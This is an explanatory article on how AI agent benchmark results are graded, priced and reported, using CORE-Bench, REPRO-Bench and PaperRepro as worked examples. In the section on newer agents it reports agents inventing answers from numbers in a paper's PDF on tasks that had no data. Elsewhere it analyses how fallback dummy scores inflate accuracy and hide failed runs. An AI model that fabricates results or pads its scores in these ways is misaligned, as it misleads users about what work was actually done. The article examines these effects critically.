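# Reporting AI agent benchmark results: valid-output rates, adjusted scores and cost caps

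## How an agent benchmark run is carried out, graded and paid for

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it take actions over many steps, such as running commands, searching the web or editing files. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare agents. Earlier AI benchmarks mostly graded a single reply, such as the answer to a multiple-choice question, but an agent may reason, write code and run it before it produces an answer. The benchmark then compares the final outcome with a known correct one, by matching text, running tests or some other method (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*).

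The usual headline figure is accuracy, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly. An agent can fail a task by reaching a wrong answer, saving a right answer in the wrong folder, saving nothing, or using up its budget before it finishes. Some benchmarks therefore publish other measures alongside accuracy. REPRO-Bench, for example, reports a full set in a single table. What each measure counts depends on how the run is carried out, graded and paid for.

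### From task prompt to grade

A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) is a well-documented example of an agent benchmark, with published logs of real runs. It has 270 tasks based on 90 scientific papers in computer science, social science and medicine. The agent receives a paper's code and data, and has to reproduce the paper's results and answer one to eight questions about them. One question reads "Report the test accuracy of the neural network after epoch 10." Others ask for a value or a label from a figure.

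Every paper yields three tasks, which share the same questions and differ in how much help the agent gets:

- On the easy level, the output of a successful run of the code is already in the folder, and the agent only has to find the right values in it.
- On the medium level, the agent gets a Dockerfile (a recipe for building the software environment that the code needs) and written instructions for using it.
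- On the hard level, it gets only the README file. It must install the libraries, work out which command to run, run it and then find the values.

Before a run starts, a managing computer creates a fresh virtual machine, copies the paper's files and the agent's code onto it, and launches the agent there. Using a fresh machine helps keep the grade valid, because data left over from earlier work can reveal answers. Zhu and colleagues cite KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast GPU code, which left correct answers in the GPU's memory, where an agent's program could read them.

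An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, which *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) defines as the prompts, tools and control logic around the model. The scaffold sends the model the task prompt and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call, such as a command to list the files in the working directory. The scaffold executes the command, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This loop continues until the agent finishes or reaches a limit.

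The loop can get long, as one of the logs published by Siegel and colleagues shows. On a hard task, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o read the README, listed the files and tried to install the required libraries from a list that did not exist. It ran the paper's script anyway, and the script failed because a package was missing. The agent found the package through a web search and installed version 0.14.4. The script failed again because it imports a component that only version 0.6 supports. The agent inferred that it might need an older version but did not find the right one before its budget ran out. In a log from the same task, after more than sixty steps, the agent was searching for the paper's page on CodeOcean, the website where the benchmark's makers had found the paper.

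An agent that gets past this point writes its answers to report.json as a list of pairs. In each pair, the key is the question as worded in the task prompt, and the value is the agent's answer. Once the agent signals that it is done, the managing computer downloads the results, deletes the virtual machine and grades the answers out of the agent's reach.

The grader is the program or person that decides whether a run's output is correct. CORE-Bench uses a program. Siegel and colleagues first reproduced every paper three times by hand, and the program accepts an answer if it falls within the 95% prediction interval, the range where a further result would be expected to fall given those three. Only 17 of the 181 questions have answers that vary from run to run, so this allowance for chance has a limited effect. A task counts as solved only if the agent answers all of its questions correctly,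 so an agent that gets seven out of eight right scores zero, the same as an agent that wrote nothing.

A program of this kind can only grade what it can find and read. A valid output is one that meets the benchmark's rules on format, name and location, whether or not its content is right. For CORE-Bench, that means a report.json with the expected keys. In another published log, the agent had an easy task that required reading a statistical value from a plot in Figure_A17.pdf. It took a value from two other figures instead and entered "> 0.05" under the correct key, so the output was valid but the answer was wrong.

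### What a run costs

Most benchmark agents use their model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The model's provider charges for each request by the token, a piece of text that is roughly four characters, or three quarters of an English word, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. Input tokens (everything the scaffold sends, including the results of tool calls) and output tokens (everything the model writes) have separate prices. According to OpenAI, the total charge is the sum of the number of tokens in each category multiplied by that category's rate.

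In autumn 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cost $4 per million input tokens, $20 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens of cached input, which is text the provider has recently processed and stored. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 for input, $50 for output and $1 for cached input. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), a paper on token use in coding tasks, explains that output costs the most because a model has to generate it one token at a time, while cached input costs the least because the provider can reuse its earlier processing when the same text is sent again.

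For an agent, nearly all the text does come back. The API that Anthropic offers keeps no record of a conversation by default, so the scaffold has to send the full history with every request. (A feature in beta testing lets later requests carry only the new messages.) The tenth request therefore contains the task prompt and everything that the model wrote and the tools returned in the first nine turns. If each turn adds m tokens to the history, the input summed over T turns is

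m × (1 + 2 + … + T) = m × T(T + 1) / 2,

which is the formula that *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026) uses to estimate caching in its own agents' logs. The total grows with the square of the number of turns, as *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) also found for agents that work in such loops. A run with twice as many turns sends about four times as much input.

Suppose that a run lasts 50 turns and that each turn adds 2,000 tokens, 500 of them written by the model. The finished conversation is 100,000 tokens long, but the scaffold has sent 2.55 million tokens of input. At the Opus 5.5 prices, without a cache, the input costs $10.20 and the output $0.50, for a total of $10.70. With a cache, the provider charges $5 per million tokens to store each token the first time and $0.20 per million each time the scaffold resends it. The input then costs $0.99 and the whole run $1.49.

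The example assumes that the cache never fails, but in a real scaffold it can. The $5 price covers five minutes of storage, so if a command runs longer, the agent's history can be charged at full price again. Editing the history has a similar effect. *Context Has a Price* (2026) points out that changing an earlier part of the prompt invalidates the cache from that point on, and that methods for cutting tokens can therefore raise the bill.

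Still, records of actual coding work look much like the example. In the sessions that *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) analysed, 94.75% of tokens were read from the cache and 0.36% were output. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 99.3% of one company's prompt tokens came from the cache, which cut its API cost by 88.6% compared with the normal input price. Neither record covers benchmark runs, but benchmark agents resend their history in the same way.

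Benchmark operators use these charges partly to enforce a cost cap, the amount of API spending at which they stop a run. Siegel and colleagues set the cap at $4 per task, citing their budget, and added a time limit of two hours. The imaginary run above would pass $4 in its thirtieth turn without a cache, but would complete all fifty turns with one. Whether a cap ends a run can therefore depend on how the scaffold and the provider handle caching, as well as on how well the agent works.

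Average cost per task is total API spending divided by the number of tasks attempted. It includes failed runs, but in CORE-Bench it excludes the cost of renting virtual machines. Kapoor and colleagues carried out 21,730 runs on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or about $1.84 per run. Their software automatically logs the tokens and cost of each run, so each benchmark doesn't need its own cost-tracking system.

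### Six ways a run can end

Strict accuracy is the share of all runs whose output is both correct and valid under every rule.

| How the run ends | Strict score | What separates it from the other endings |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and correct | 1 | Strict accuracy |
| Valid and wrong | 0 | Applicability rate minus strict accuracy |
| Correct in content but misplaced | 0 | Adjusted accuracy minus strict accuracy |
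| Malformed or missing | 0 | Part of the gap between the applicability rate and 100%; inspecting the files isolates it |
| Stopped by a cost or time limit before a valid output exists | 0 | A count of runs that reached the limit |
| Broken by the test infrastructure | 0, unless the operator repeats the run | Error logs |

The applicability rate is the share of all runs that produce a valid output. Reporting it alongside strict accuracy, the share of all runs that produce a correct answer, shows how often an agent answered wrongly and how often it gave no usable answer. Dividing strict accuracy by the applicability rate gives conditional accuracy, the share of valid outputs that are correct.

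CORE-Bench's published results give accuracy and cost but no applicability rate, which makes it hard to tell why one agent scored higher than another. Siegel and colleagues tested AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, and found that it sometimes failed to create report.json or left out the correct keys. They built a modified version, CORE-Agent, adding hints on how to approach the tasks and an automatic check that the file exists and has the right keys. On the easy level, with the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, accuracy rose from 8.89% to 44.44%. Some of that gain presumably came from answers that AutoGPT had found but failed to deliver. But the check and the hints were added together, so accuracy and cost alone don't show how much each contributed.

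If an agent writes a correct report.json to a subfolder, a strict grader won't find it and will score the run as if the agent had never written a file. An adjusted score can distinguish these cases. It is accuracy or applicability recomputed after relaxing a stated rule, here the rule on where the file must be. The rise in accuracy is the share of runs that had the right content in the wrong place.

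It is debatable whether such runs deserve credit. Zhu and colleagues count breaking the stated format rules as a true failure. There is a good case for this, because a user whose software expects a file in one folder gains little from a file in another. The case is much weaker when the benchmark never stated the rule. They cite an analysis in which unstated assumptions about answer formats lowered measured performance by 5.3%, and their checklist for benchmark makers includes specifying the required format in the task description.

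Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search run logs and found that the agent's final answer violated an explicit instruction in over 60% of failed runs on CORE-Bench and on the web-research benchmark AssistantBench. These violations include breaking instructions about how to solve the task, so the figure can't be used to estimate how many outputs were invalid.

A run stopped by a limit can still count as valid, because validity depends only on the output it leaves. An agent may save a placeholder early as a fallback answer, so that a later failure still leaves a valid output. If the cost cap then stops the run and the benchmark grades whatever is on disk, the run counts as valid but usually wrong. Without the placeholder, the same run would lower the applicability rate. An average cost close to the cap means that many runs came near it, but only a count of stopped runs shows how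 many reached it.

Infrastructure failures are the hardest to see in a results table. Siegel and colleagues warn that their software occasionally fails to download an agent's results because of a cloud provider error, and they tell users to restart the unfinished tasks. Zhu and colleagues recommend detecting API interruptions and halting the evaluation. If an operator does neither, the agent may score zero because of a network fault. Kapoor and colleagues note that scaffolds can also fail silently, and the result then understates what the agent can do. They found at least one barrier in the environment, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file, in roughly 40% of failed runs on CORE-Bench, AssistantBench and the scientific programming benchmark SciCode. An agent may meet a barrier and then fail for some other reason, so 40% is better read as an upper limit on the share of failures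 that these barriers caused. A person or program would have to read the logs to lower that limit, because it can't be done with accuracy, applicability and cost figures alone.

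## One benchmark's results table: REPRO-Bench

On CORE-Bench, an agent reruns a paper's code and reports the resulting numbers. REPRO-Bench also requires it to judge whether the authors' shared data and code produce the published results. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *REPRO-BENCH*, tested three agents on 112 social science papers and reported accuracy, applicability, adjusted scores and cost in one table.

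### The task and the rules for a valid answer

Every paper in the benchmark has a public report by researchers who tried to reproduce it. Ninety-two papers come from a mass reproduction project covering leading economics and political science journals. Many of those held up well, so Hu and colleagues added 20 papers with known problems: 11 from the Institute for Replication's discussion papers, seven from the Retraction Watch database and two from Twitter/X. A team of five then read the reports and agreed on a score for each paper.

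| Score | Meaning | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The major findings are irreproducible | 20 |
| 2 | The code has minor inconsistencies or errors | 36 |
| 3 | The paper has minor reporting problems, such as rounding errors | 8 |
| 4 | The major findings are fully reproducible | 48 |

A paper can score a 2 or a 3 because of a very small fault. One paper that scored 2 coded missing values for gender inconsistently, but this didn't change its main findings. In one paper that scored 3, the authors seem to have rounded 3.848456 to 3.85 and then to 3.9.

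The agent starts in a folder with the paper as a PDF and its reproduction package (the authors' data, code and documentation). The average package has 142 files and is 4.2 GB. The task prompt lists the major findings to check, five on average, and the agent can run any command and install any software it needs.

Its final answer is a single digit. The agent must save it in a file called reproducibility_score.json, as an integer under the entry reproducibility_score. Hu and colleagues treat the file as valid if it meets two conditions:

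1. It has the correct format and name.
2. It is in the root folder, where the agent started.

A run counts towards the applicability rate only if it meets both conditions. To count towards accuracy, its score must also exactly match the one based on the reproduction report, so a 3 counts as wrong if the report-based score is 4. The adjusted versions of both measures drop the second condition.

A valid file is weak evidence that the agent did any work. An agent can write a digit from 1 to 4 without opening the paper, and sometimes it will be right. On CORE-Bench, where many answers are specific numbers, a guess would rarely be right.

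### The table in percentages and in tasks

Siegel and colleagues had already compared two of the agents, AutoGPT and CORE-Agent, on CORE-Bench. The third, SWE-Agent, is designed to fix issues in GitHub projects. All three ran on the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Hu and colleagues stopped any run whose API costs passed $4.

| Agent | Average cost per task | Strict accuracy | Adjusted accuracy | Strict applicability | Adjusted applicability |
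|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | $2.03 | 20.5% | 20.5% | 60.7% | 60.7% |
| CORE-Agent | $2.00 | 21.4% | 21.4% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| SWE-Agent | $1.20 | 1.8% | 10.7% | 1.8% | 19.6% |

Hu and colleagues give adjusted values only where they differ from the strict ones, so the two are equal for AutoGPT and CORE-Agent. All three agents scored below the 25% expected from picking one of the four scores at random.

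Each percentage corresponds to a whole number of the 112 tasks. AutoGPT had 23 correct answers among 68 valid files, and CORE-Agent had 24 among 52. SWE-Agent had 2 among 2, or 12 among 22 after adjustment. Subtracting these counts from one another shows how the runs ended:

| Agent | Valid and correct | Valid and wrong | Correct but misplaced | Wrong and misplaced | No file with the right name and format |
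|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 23 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 44 |
| CORE-Agent | 24 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| SWE-Agent | 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 90 |

SWE-Agent saved 20 files in the wrong folder, and 10 of them had the right score, so relaxing the location rule multiplies its accuracy by six. But location alone explains only 10 of its 110 failures under the strict rules. In 90 others, it left no usable file anywhere.

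AutoGPT and CORE-Agent had no files disqualified under the location rule. Their accuracies differ by one task, but AutoGPT gave more wrong answers and CORE-Agent more often gave no answer. When CORE-Agent answered, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 34% for AutoGPT, though it may have answered on easier papers.

Because all three agents used the same model, the differences between them must come from their scaffolds or from chance. With 112 tasks, an accuracy of 21% has a 95% margin of error of nearly 8 points, so CORE-Agent's one-task lead is too small to show which agent is better. The gap of 16 valid files between the two is harder to attribute to chance.

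The last column still combines runs that reached the cap with runs that crashed or left a malformed or missing file. The average costs give only a loose upper limit on the share of runs that reached the cap. With a $4 cap and an average cost of about $2 per run, at most about half of AutoGPT's and CORE-Agent's runs can have reached it. For SWE-Agent, the limit is 30%.

The counts also help catch an error in the analysis. Hu and colleagues give the three agents' average accuracy as 54% on packages with a single data format and 52% on packages with several. These can't be averages, because no agent got above 21.4% overall. They are close to the sums of the three agents' accuracies. If they are sums, the real averages are about 18% and 17%.

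The wrong answers also have very different causes. Hu and colleagues read the logs of every run in which an agent gave a 1 to a paper that deserved a 4. Most often, the agent had failed to find files. In one task the package contained all the data, but two files were outside the folder where the code ran, and both AutoGPT and CORE-Agent concluded that data were missing. Other runs went wrong because the agent couldn't install a library or wrote a faulty script to compare the results. In some, the agent missed error messages because the statistics program Stata writes them to a log file, not the terminal. In many of these runs, the agent gave a verdict on the paper without seeing its results.

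The opposite mistake, giving a 4 to a paper that deserved a 1, had more to do with skipped work. The agent had both inspected the code and compared its results with the paper in only 42% of those runs.

### REPRO-Agent and its dummy score

Hu and colleagues used these findings to build REPRO-Agent, which is CORE-Agent with three additions to its instructions:

- It should follow a four-phase workflow taken from successful runs: survey the folder and read the paper, inspect the code, edit and run it, then compare the results.
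- It should write a dummy score in the first step and refine it later.
- It should watch for common errors, such as data files that aren't in the folder named by the README.

The dummy score is a fallback answer. REPRO-Agent reached 92.9% applicability and 36.6% accuracy, or 104 valid files and 41 correct answers. It is a modified version of CORE-Agent, so CORE-Agent is a more direct comparison than AutoGPT. The changes doubled valid files from 52 to 104 and raised correct answers from 24 to 41. Hu and colleagues compare REPRO-Agent's applicability with AutoGPT's, which was the highest of the original three agents.

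The dummy score probably accounts for most of the extra files. Its effect on accuracy is much less clear, because Hu and colleagues made all three changes at once. A dummy score can also be right by luck, and readers can't tell from the final file whether the agent ever revised it. It would help to know how many runs ended with the dummy score unchanged, but Hu and colleagues don't report this. They also don't report REPRO-Agent's cost, so readers can't tell from the table whether the gain in accuracy came with higher spending.

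The workflow and the list of errors came from runs on the same 112 papers that Hu and colleagues then used to test REPRO-Agent. The advice is general enough that it would probably help elsewhere, but its effect on new papers could well be smaller.

### PaperRepro and the corrected benchmark

*PaperRepro* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among several agents. One sets up the software and plans the order of the scripts. Another runs them, editing copies of the code where necessary so that it saves to files any results that would otherwise only appear on screen. A third compares those files with the paper and chooses the score. With GPT-4o and the same $4 cap, PaperRepro reached 44.6% accuracy and 100% applicability at an average cost of $1.93. It produced 50 correct answers and 62 wrong ones, with no missing files.

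Zhang and colleagues list SWE-Agent at 10.7% accuracy and 19.6% applicability in their results table, which doesn't label these as adjusted values, though they are. Their applicability column has the same heading as the original paper's, but uses a looser definition based only on format and name. Anyone who compared the two papers without checking the definitions would see SWE-Agent's applicability rise elevenfold, although the runs are the same.

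PaperRepro also seems to have had two attempts at each task. Zhang and colleagues ran each experiment twice and used the first result if both were wrong, which implies that one correct run was enough. They took the older agents' figures from Hu and colleagues, who mention no second attempt. A journal editor using PaperRepro couldn't choose the better of two runs without already knowing the answer. PaperRepro's lead over REPRO-Agent is nine tasks, or 8 percentage points. A gap of that size could be luck even if both agents had the same number of attempts. If the two sets of results are treated as independent samples, the gap would have to be about 13 points to rule out chance at the usual 95% level.

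Zhang and colleagues add a measure called executability to indicate whether an agent ran the package. They take the 92 papers with a true score of 2, 3 or 4 and count how often the agent's score is also in that range. PaperRepro's score was in the range for 60 papers (65.2%), AutoGPT's for 42, CORE-Agent's for 36 and SWE-Agent's for 15. This makes some sense, because an agent that can't run the code often concludes that the paper is irreproducible and answers 1. But the measure depends on the agent's score and not on any record of the code running, so an agent that always answered 4 would have an executability of 100% without running anything.

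PaperRepro gave each of the other 32 papers a 1. Zhang and colleagues attribute 14 of these errors to failed setup, such as a missing library, and seven to running the wrong script or running scripts in the wrong order. In six more, the code ran but PaperRepro didn't save the right results or couldn't match them to the findings. Two failed repairs and a timeout account for another three. A different agent might have left no file in many of these runs, which would have lowered its applicability rate. PaperRepro left a valid file each time, so its applicability rate stayed perfect and these breakdowns appear in the table as wrong answers.

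For the remaining two papers, Zhang and colleagues suspected that the benchmark was wrong. They checked all 112 tasks against the public reports and packages and found problems in 13. In six, they removed findings that the package couldn't support. In three, they revised the original score because it reflected problems outside the listed findings. In the last four, the score was wrong, for example because a paper counted as reproducible although required data were missing. Errors in up to seven scores affect a small share of the benchmark, but that is much more than a one-task difference between two agents.

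On the corrected version, REPRO-Bench-S, PaperRepro's accuracy rose to 50.9%, CORE-Agent's to 23.2%, AutoGPT's to 21.4% and SWE-Agent's to 11.6%. The ranking stayed the same. The corrections to the true scores can't explain the whole change, because the older agents' applicability, which doesn't depend on those scores, also rose by two or three files each.

Zhang and colleagues also sorted the papers by how hard their packages are to run. PaperRepro was right on 75.0% of the easiest group, where the documentation is clear and at most two files need small edits. It was right on 33.3% of the hardest group, where the instructions are usually unclear or many files need changes.

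### Newer agents on similar work

PaperRepro dates from 2026 but used GPT-4o, as the earlier agents did, so all of these results are for models from 2024. For a human comparison, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 288 researchers were assigned to 103 teams at events between February and November 2024. Teams working without AI had a reproduction rate of 94%, compared with 37% for teams that left the work to ChatGPT with only limited human oversight.

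Newer agents do much better on related tasks. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, June 2026) introduced SocSci-Repro-Bench, which has 221 tasks from 54 papers. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, answered 93.4% of tasks correctly, averaged over three runs. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, answered 62.1% correctly. Claude Code got every task right on 78.0% of the papers, and Codex did so on 35.8%.

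Alizadeh and colleagues report a failure rate, the share of tasks on which the agent couldn't get the code to finish or produce the expected output. This is roughly 100% minus the applicability rate. Claude Code had no failures, while Codex failed on 17.8% of tasks. Of every 100 tasks, Codex got about 62 right and 20 wrong, and failed to answer 18. Leaving out the failures raises its accuracy to 75.5%, still well below Claude Code's, so missing answers explain only part of the gap. Codex's score also depended on the prompt, rising from 47.2% with the one written for Claude Code to 62.1% after Alizadeh and colleagues added advice on fixing broken paths and missing software.

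The difference between PaperRepro's 44.6% and the 93.4% reported by Alizadeh and colleagues is not evidence of progress, because the tasks were different. Alizadeh and colleagues kept only results that came out the same in three manual runs, plus ten tasks with missing data, for which the right answer is "No Data". Their prompts also identified the main scripts to run. The agents had to report specific results but did not have to score papers from 1 to 4. Scoring is difficult in itself, and PaperRepro correctly identified only 14% of the score-2 papers.

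CORE-Bench is a better measure of the change. When it came out in 2024, the best agent solved 19% of the hard tasks across all fields. Claude Code and Codex solved every task that Alizadeh and colleagues gave them from its 28 social science papers. After the researchers removed titles, author names and other identifying details, accuracy fell to 88.9% and 76.5%, still far above the 2024 result. The drop suggests that the agents had found or inferred some answers from those details.

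Alizadeh and colleagues also tested what happens when an agent has more help, or more pressure, to produce an answer. In one condition they gave it the paper's PDF. In another they added a prompt telling it to try different defensible analyses and choose the results closest to the published ones. Codex responded as follows:

| What Codex received | Failed tasks | Accuracy, all tasks | Accuracy, ten "No Data" tasks |
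|---|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 17.8% | 62.1% | 100% |
| Data, code and PDF | 12.2% | 65.4% | 90.0% |
| Data, code, PDF and added prompt | 0.5% | 74.1% | 60.0% |

Failures almost disappeared and overall accuracy rose by 12 points. But on tasks that nobody could complete, Codex increasingly made up an answer using numbers from the PDF. Claude Code did the same, and its score on these tasks fell from 100% to 63.3% with the PDF and was 70.0% with the added prompt. Each percentage comes from only 30 answers, from ten tasks in three runs. Still, the results show that an agent can answer more often and score higher overall while getting worse at recognising when it has no basis for an answer.

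Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, withheld the original code, so agents had to write their own from a description of each paper's methods. They tested seven combinations of model and scaffold on 48 papers and reported completion separately from correctness. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 filled in the most table cells, 90%. GPT-5.4 in the OpenCode scaffold filled in 86% but was more accurate, with 91% of the coefficients it produced matching the sign of the original. In the mini-SWE-agent scaffold, the same model matched only 75%, not far above the 68% an agent would get by always guessing a positive sign. Of the combinations with recorded costs, GPT-5.4 in OpenCode was the most expensive.

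Other recent results vary widely with the task and with what counts as success. In *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) used Claude to direct a workflow in which fixed programs did the calculations. The workflow fully reproduced the regression coefficients of 237 out of 251 political science papers (94.4%), a total that excludes papers in the original sample of 384 whose materials weren't accessible. In medicine, an agent built by Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* reproduced 77.4% of 2,190 individual claims from 20 papers.

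Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) found much lower rates of complete success in *PAPERBENCHX*, which covers 93 tasks from 12 research areas. Agents had to turn published claims into working simulations and analyses. The best of ten agent configurations earned 59.08% with partial credit but fully reproduced only 13 tasks. On 71 tasks, no configuration achieved a full reproduction.

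## What arithmetic shows about accuracy and applicability

On REPRO-Bench, an agent that rarely produces a valid file can have the same accuracy as one that always produces a valid file but is usually wrong. Readers can use the published counts to tell these two weaknesses apart and to compare each agent with simple guessing.

### Accuracy as a product

Suppose that an agent attempts N tasks, leaves V valid outputs and gets C of them right. Then

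C / N = (V / N) × (C / V).

Accuracy (C / N) is the applicability rate (V / N) multiplied by conditional accuracy (C / V). For CORE-Agent, 46.4% × 46.2% = 21.4%.

| Agent | Accuracy | Applicability | Conditional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperRepro | 44.6% | 100% | 44.6% (50 of 112) |
| REPRO-Agent | 36.6% | 92.9% | 39.4% (41 of 104) |
| CORE-Agent | 21.4% | 46.4% | 46.2% (24 of 52) |
| AutoGPT | 20.5% | 60.7% | 33.8% (23 of 68) |
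| SWE-Agent, adjusted | 10.7% | 19.6% | 54.5% (12 of 22) |

Ranking the agents by conditional accuracy instead of accuracy moves SWE-Agent from last to first and puts CORE-Agent ahead of PaperRepro. Under the strict rules, SWE-Agent's conditional accuracy is 100% because it produced two valid files and both were correct.

The product of applicability and conditional accuracy also shows where an improvement came from. REPRO-Agent got 1.71 times as many answers right as CORE-Agent, the agent it modifies. Its applicability was twice as high and its conditional accuracy was 0.85 times as high, so the whole gain came from answering more often. It got about one more correct answer for every three extra files.

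### Which tasks an agent answers

REPRO-Agent's conditional accuracy may be lower because it also had to answer on papers that were hard to run, while CORE-Agent may have left files mostly for the easy ones. The lower accuracy therefore doesn't show that REPRO-Agent is worse than CORE-Agent at judging papers.

PaperRepro's results on the corrected benchmark show how large this selection effect can be. In Zhang and colleagues' difficulty groups, it was right on 21 of 28 easy papers, 20 of 36 medium ones and 16 of 48 hard ones. If it had crashed on every hard paper, its conditional accuracy would have risen from 50.9% to 64.1% without it judging any paper better, and its accuracy would have fallen from 50.9% to 36.6%.

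The fair way to compare two agents' conditional accuracy is to use only the tasks that both answered. The results table doesn't identify those tasks. CORE-Agent produced 52 valid files and AutoGPT produced 68, so the number of tasks they both answered could be anywhere from 8 to 52.

The same problem comes up when researchers try to save money by running only part of a benchmark. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, tested a rule that picks the better of two agents from a partial run, or makes no decision if the evidence is weak. With a quarter of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, the rule kept its error rates within the 5% target but left 93.6% of comparisons undecided. Huang recommends reporting the undecided share next to the error rate, for much the same reason that conditional accuracy should be reported with the applicability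 rate.

### Is CORE-Agent worse than guessing?

Hu and colleagues compare CORE-Agent with random guessing, a reasonable comparison for a user who needs a verdict on every paper. Guessing would get 28 verdicts right on average, and CORE-Agent got 24 right.

But the 25% baseline assumes an answer every time. A guesser who answered only 46.4% of the tasks would average 13 correct answers, for an accuracy of 11.6%. CORE-Agent got 24 right, almost twice as many, and the chance of doing at least that well with 52 random guesses is less than one in 1,000. The choice of which papers to answer can't explain this result, because a random guess has the same one-in-four chance on every paper. CORE-Agent therefore did better than chance when it answered, and its low accuracy comes largely from the 60 papers on which it gave no valid answer.

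The evidence that AutoGPT did better than guessing is weaker. It got 23 of 68 right, where guessing would average 17. A guesser would get 23 or more right about 6.5% of the time.

It isn't even clear that CORE-Agent's accuracy is really below 25%. The 95% confidence interval for 24 correct answers out of 112 runs from about 15% to 30%. (A method for computing 95% intervals should capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples.) These figures come from the Wilson formula, where p is the observed accuracy and z is 1.96:

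[p + z²/2N ± z × √(p(1 − p)/N + z²/4N²)] / (1 + z²/N).

The more familiar formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/N), gives 14% to 29% here, but it tends to produce intervals that are too narrow on small benchmarks. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. The formula is also unreliable when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. For SWE-Agent's two correct answers out of two, it gives 100% with no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval runs from 34% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also supports using Wilson intervals, which had close to 95% coverage at every size tested from 15 to 100 items. Intervals from the common t method had 72% coverage at 15 items and 91%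 at 100.

### How much a fallback answer can add

If random guesses are right a quarter of the time, an agent can raise its accuracy by guessing instead of leaving an answer blank. Replacing CORE-Agent's 60 missing answers with random guesses would add 15 correct answers on average, for a total of 39, or 34.8%. REPRO-Agent, with its dummy score, got 41 right.

This calculation uses only the published counts because Hu and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the dummy score. It shows that guessing alone could account for most of the gain. With 60 guesses, CORE-Agent would get at least 41 correct answers about a third of the time. REPRO-Agent still left eight papers without a valid file, so a closer comparison would give CORE-Agent only 52 guesses. It would then average 37 correct answers and reach at least 41 about 13% of the time. The new workflow and the list of common errors may well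 have helped, but the totals are weak evidence that they did.

The benefit of a fallback also depends on which score the agent saves, because the four scores aren't equally common. The estimates below assume that the 60 papers CORE-Agent missed have the same mix of scores as the whole benchmark:

| Fallback for the 60 missing answers | Expected correct answers | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 21.4% |
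| Always 3 | 28.3 | 25.3% |
| Always 1 | 34.7 | 31.0% |
| Random score | 39.0 | 34.8% |
| Always 2 | 43.3 | 38.6% |
| Always 4 | 49.7 | 44.4% |

With a fallback of 4, CORE-Agent would be expected to match PaperRepro's 50 correct answers without judging a single extra paper.

Zhang and colleagues warn that a fallback like REPRO-Agent's may hide failures and produce unreliable scores. They couldn't test REPRO-Agent on their corrected benchmark because the agent's code isn't public.

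Fallback scores can still be useful. Someone deciding which of 112 papers to check first may prefer a rough verdict on all of them to a blank for half. An agent that keeps updating its saved score also preserves what it has learned if the run hits the cost cap. After reading the paper and inspecting the code, it may have good grounds for a score even if it never finishes running the scripts. But the user needs to know that the score is provisional, and REPRO-Bench's one-entry file can't record this. A second entry for whether the agent had compared any results would let the benchmark report finished and provisional answers separately.

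### The majority baseline

An agent that ignored every paper and always answered 4 would be right on 48 of the 112 tasks, or 42.9%. That score is higher than every agent's in the table except PaperRepro's, which got two more right. On the corrected benchmark, where 51 papers have a score of 4, PaperRepro's lead over this strategy is six papers.

Hu and colleagues gave the agents no information about how common each score was, so random guessing is the fairer comparison for what they could have done by luck. But *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026), which reports both baselines, explains that a model has to beat the majority baseline to show that it captures more than the most common answer. An agent could still lean towards 4 without seeing the distribution, by assuming that papers in leading journals usually hold up.

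PaperRepro and this constant answer have almost the same accuracy, but PaperRepro correctly gave a 1 to 17 of the 20 irreproducible papers, while always answering 4 would catch none of them. If each of the four scores counts equally, PaperRepro is right about 42% of the time, compared with 25% for the constant answer. This is a large difference for a journal that wants to find unreliable papers. However, PaperRepro also wrongly gave a 1 to 32 other papers, so only about a third of its 1s were right.

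Guessing baselines also need to allow for the number of attempts. PaperRepro seems to have had two attempts at each task. Two independent random guesses would include the right score 1 − 0.75² = 43.8% of the time, or on 49 of the 112 papers, and PaperRepro got 50 right. A 25% baseline is therefore too low for a score that takes the better of two attempts. The similar totals don't show that PaperRepro was guessing, since two guesses per paper would catch only about nine of the 20 irreproducible papers.

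*Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (Yauney and Mimno, 2024) addresses a milder version of this problem, in which researchers try several prompts on the same data and report the best score. Its baseline is the expected score of the best of several random guessers. Across six models and 16 tasks, more than 20% of the results that beat ordinary guessing did not beat this baseline.

### When wrong answers should cost points

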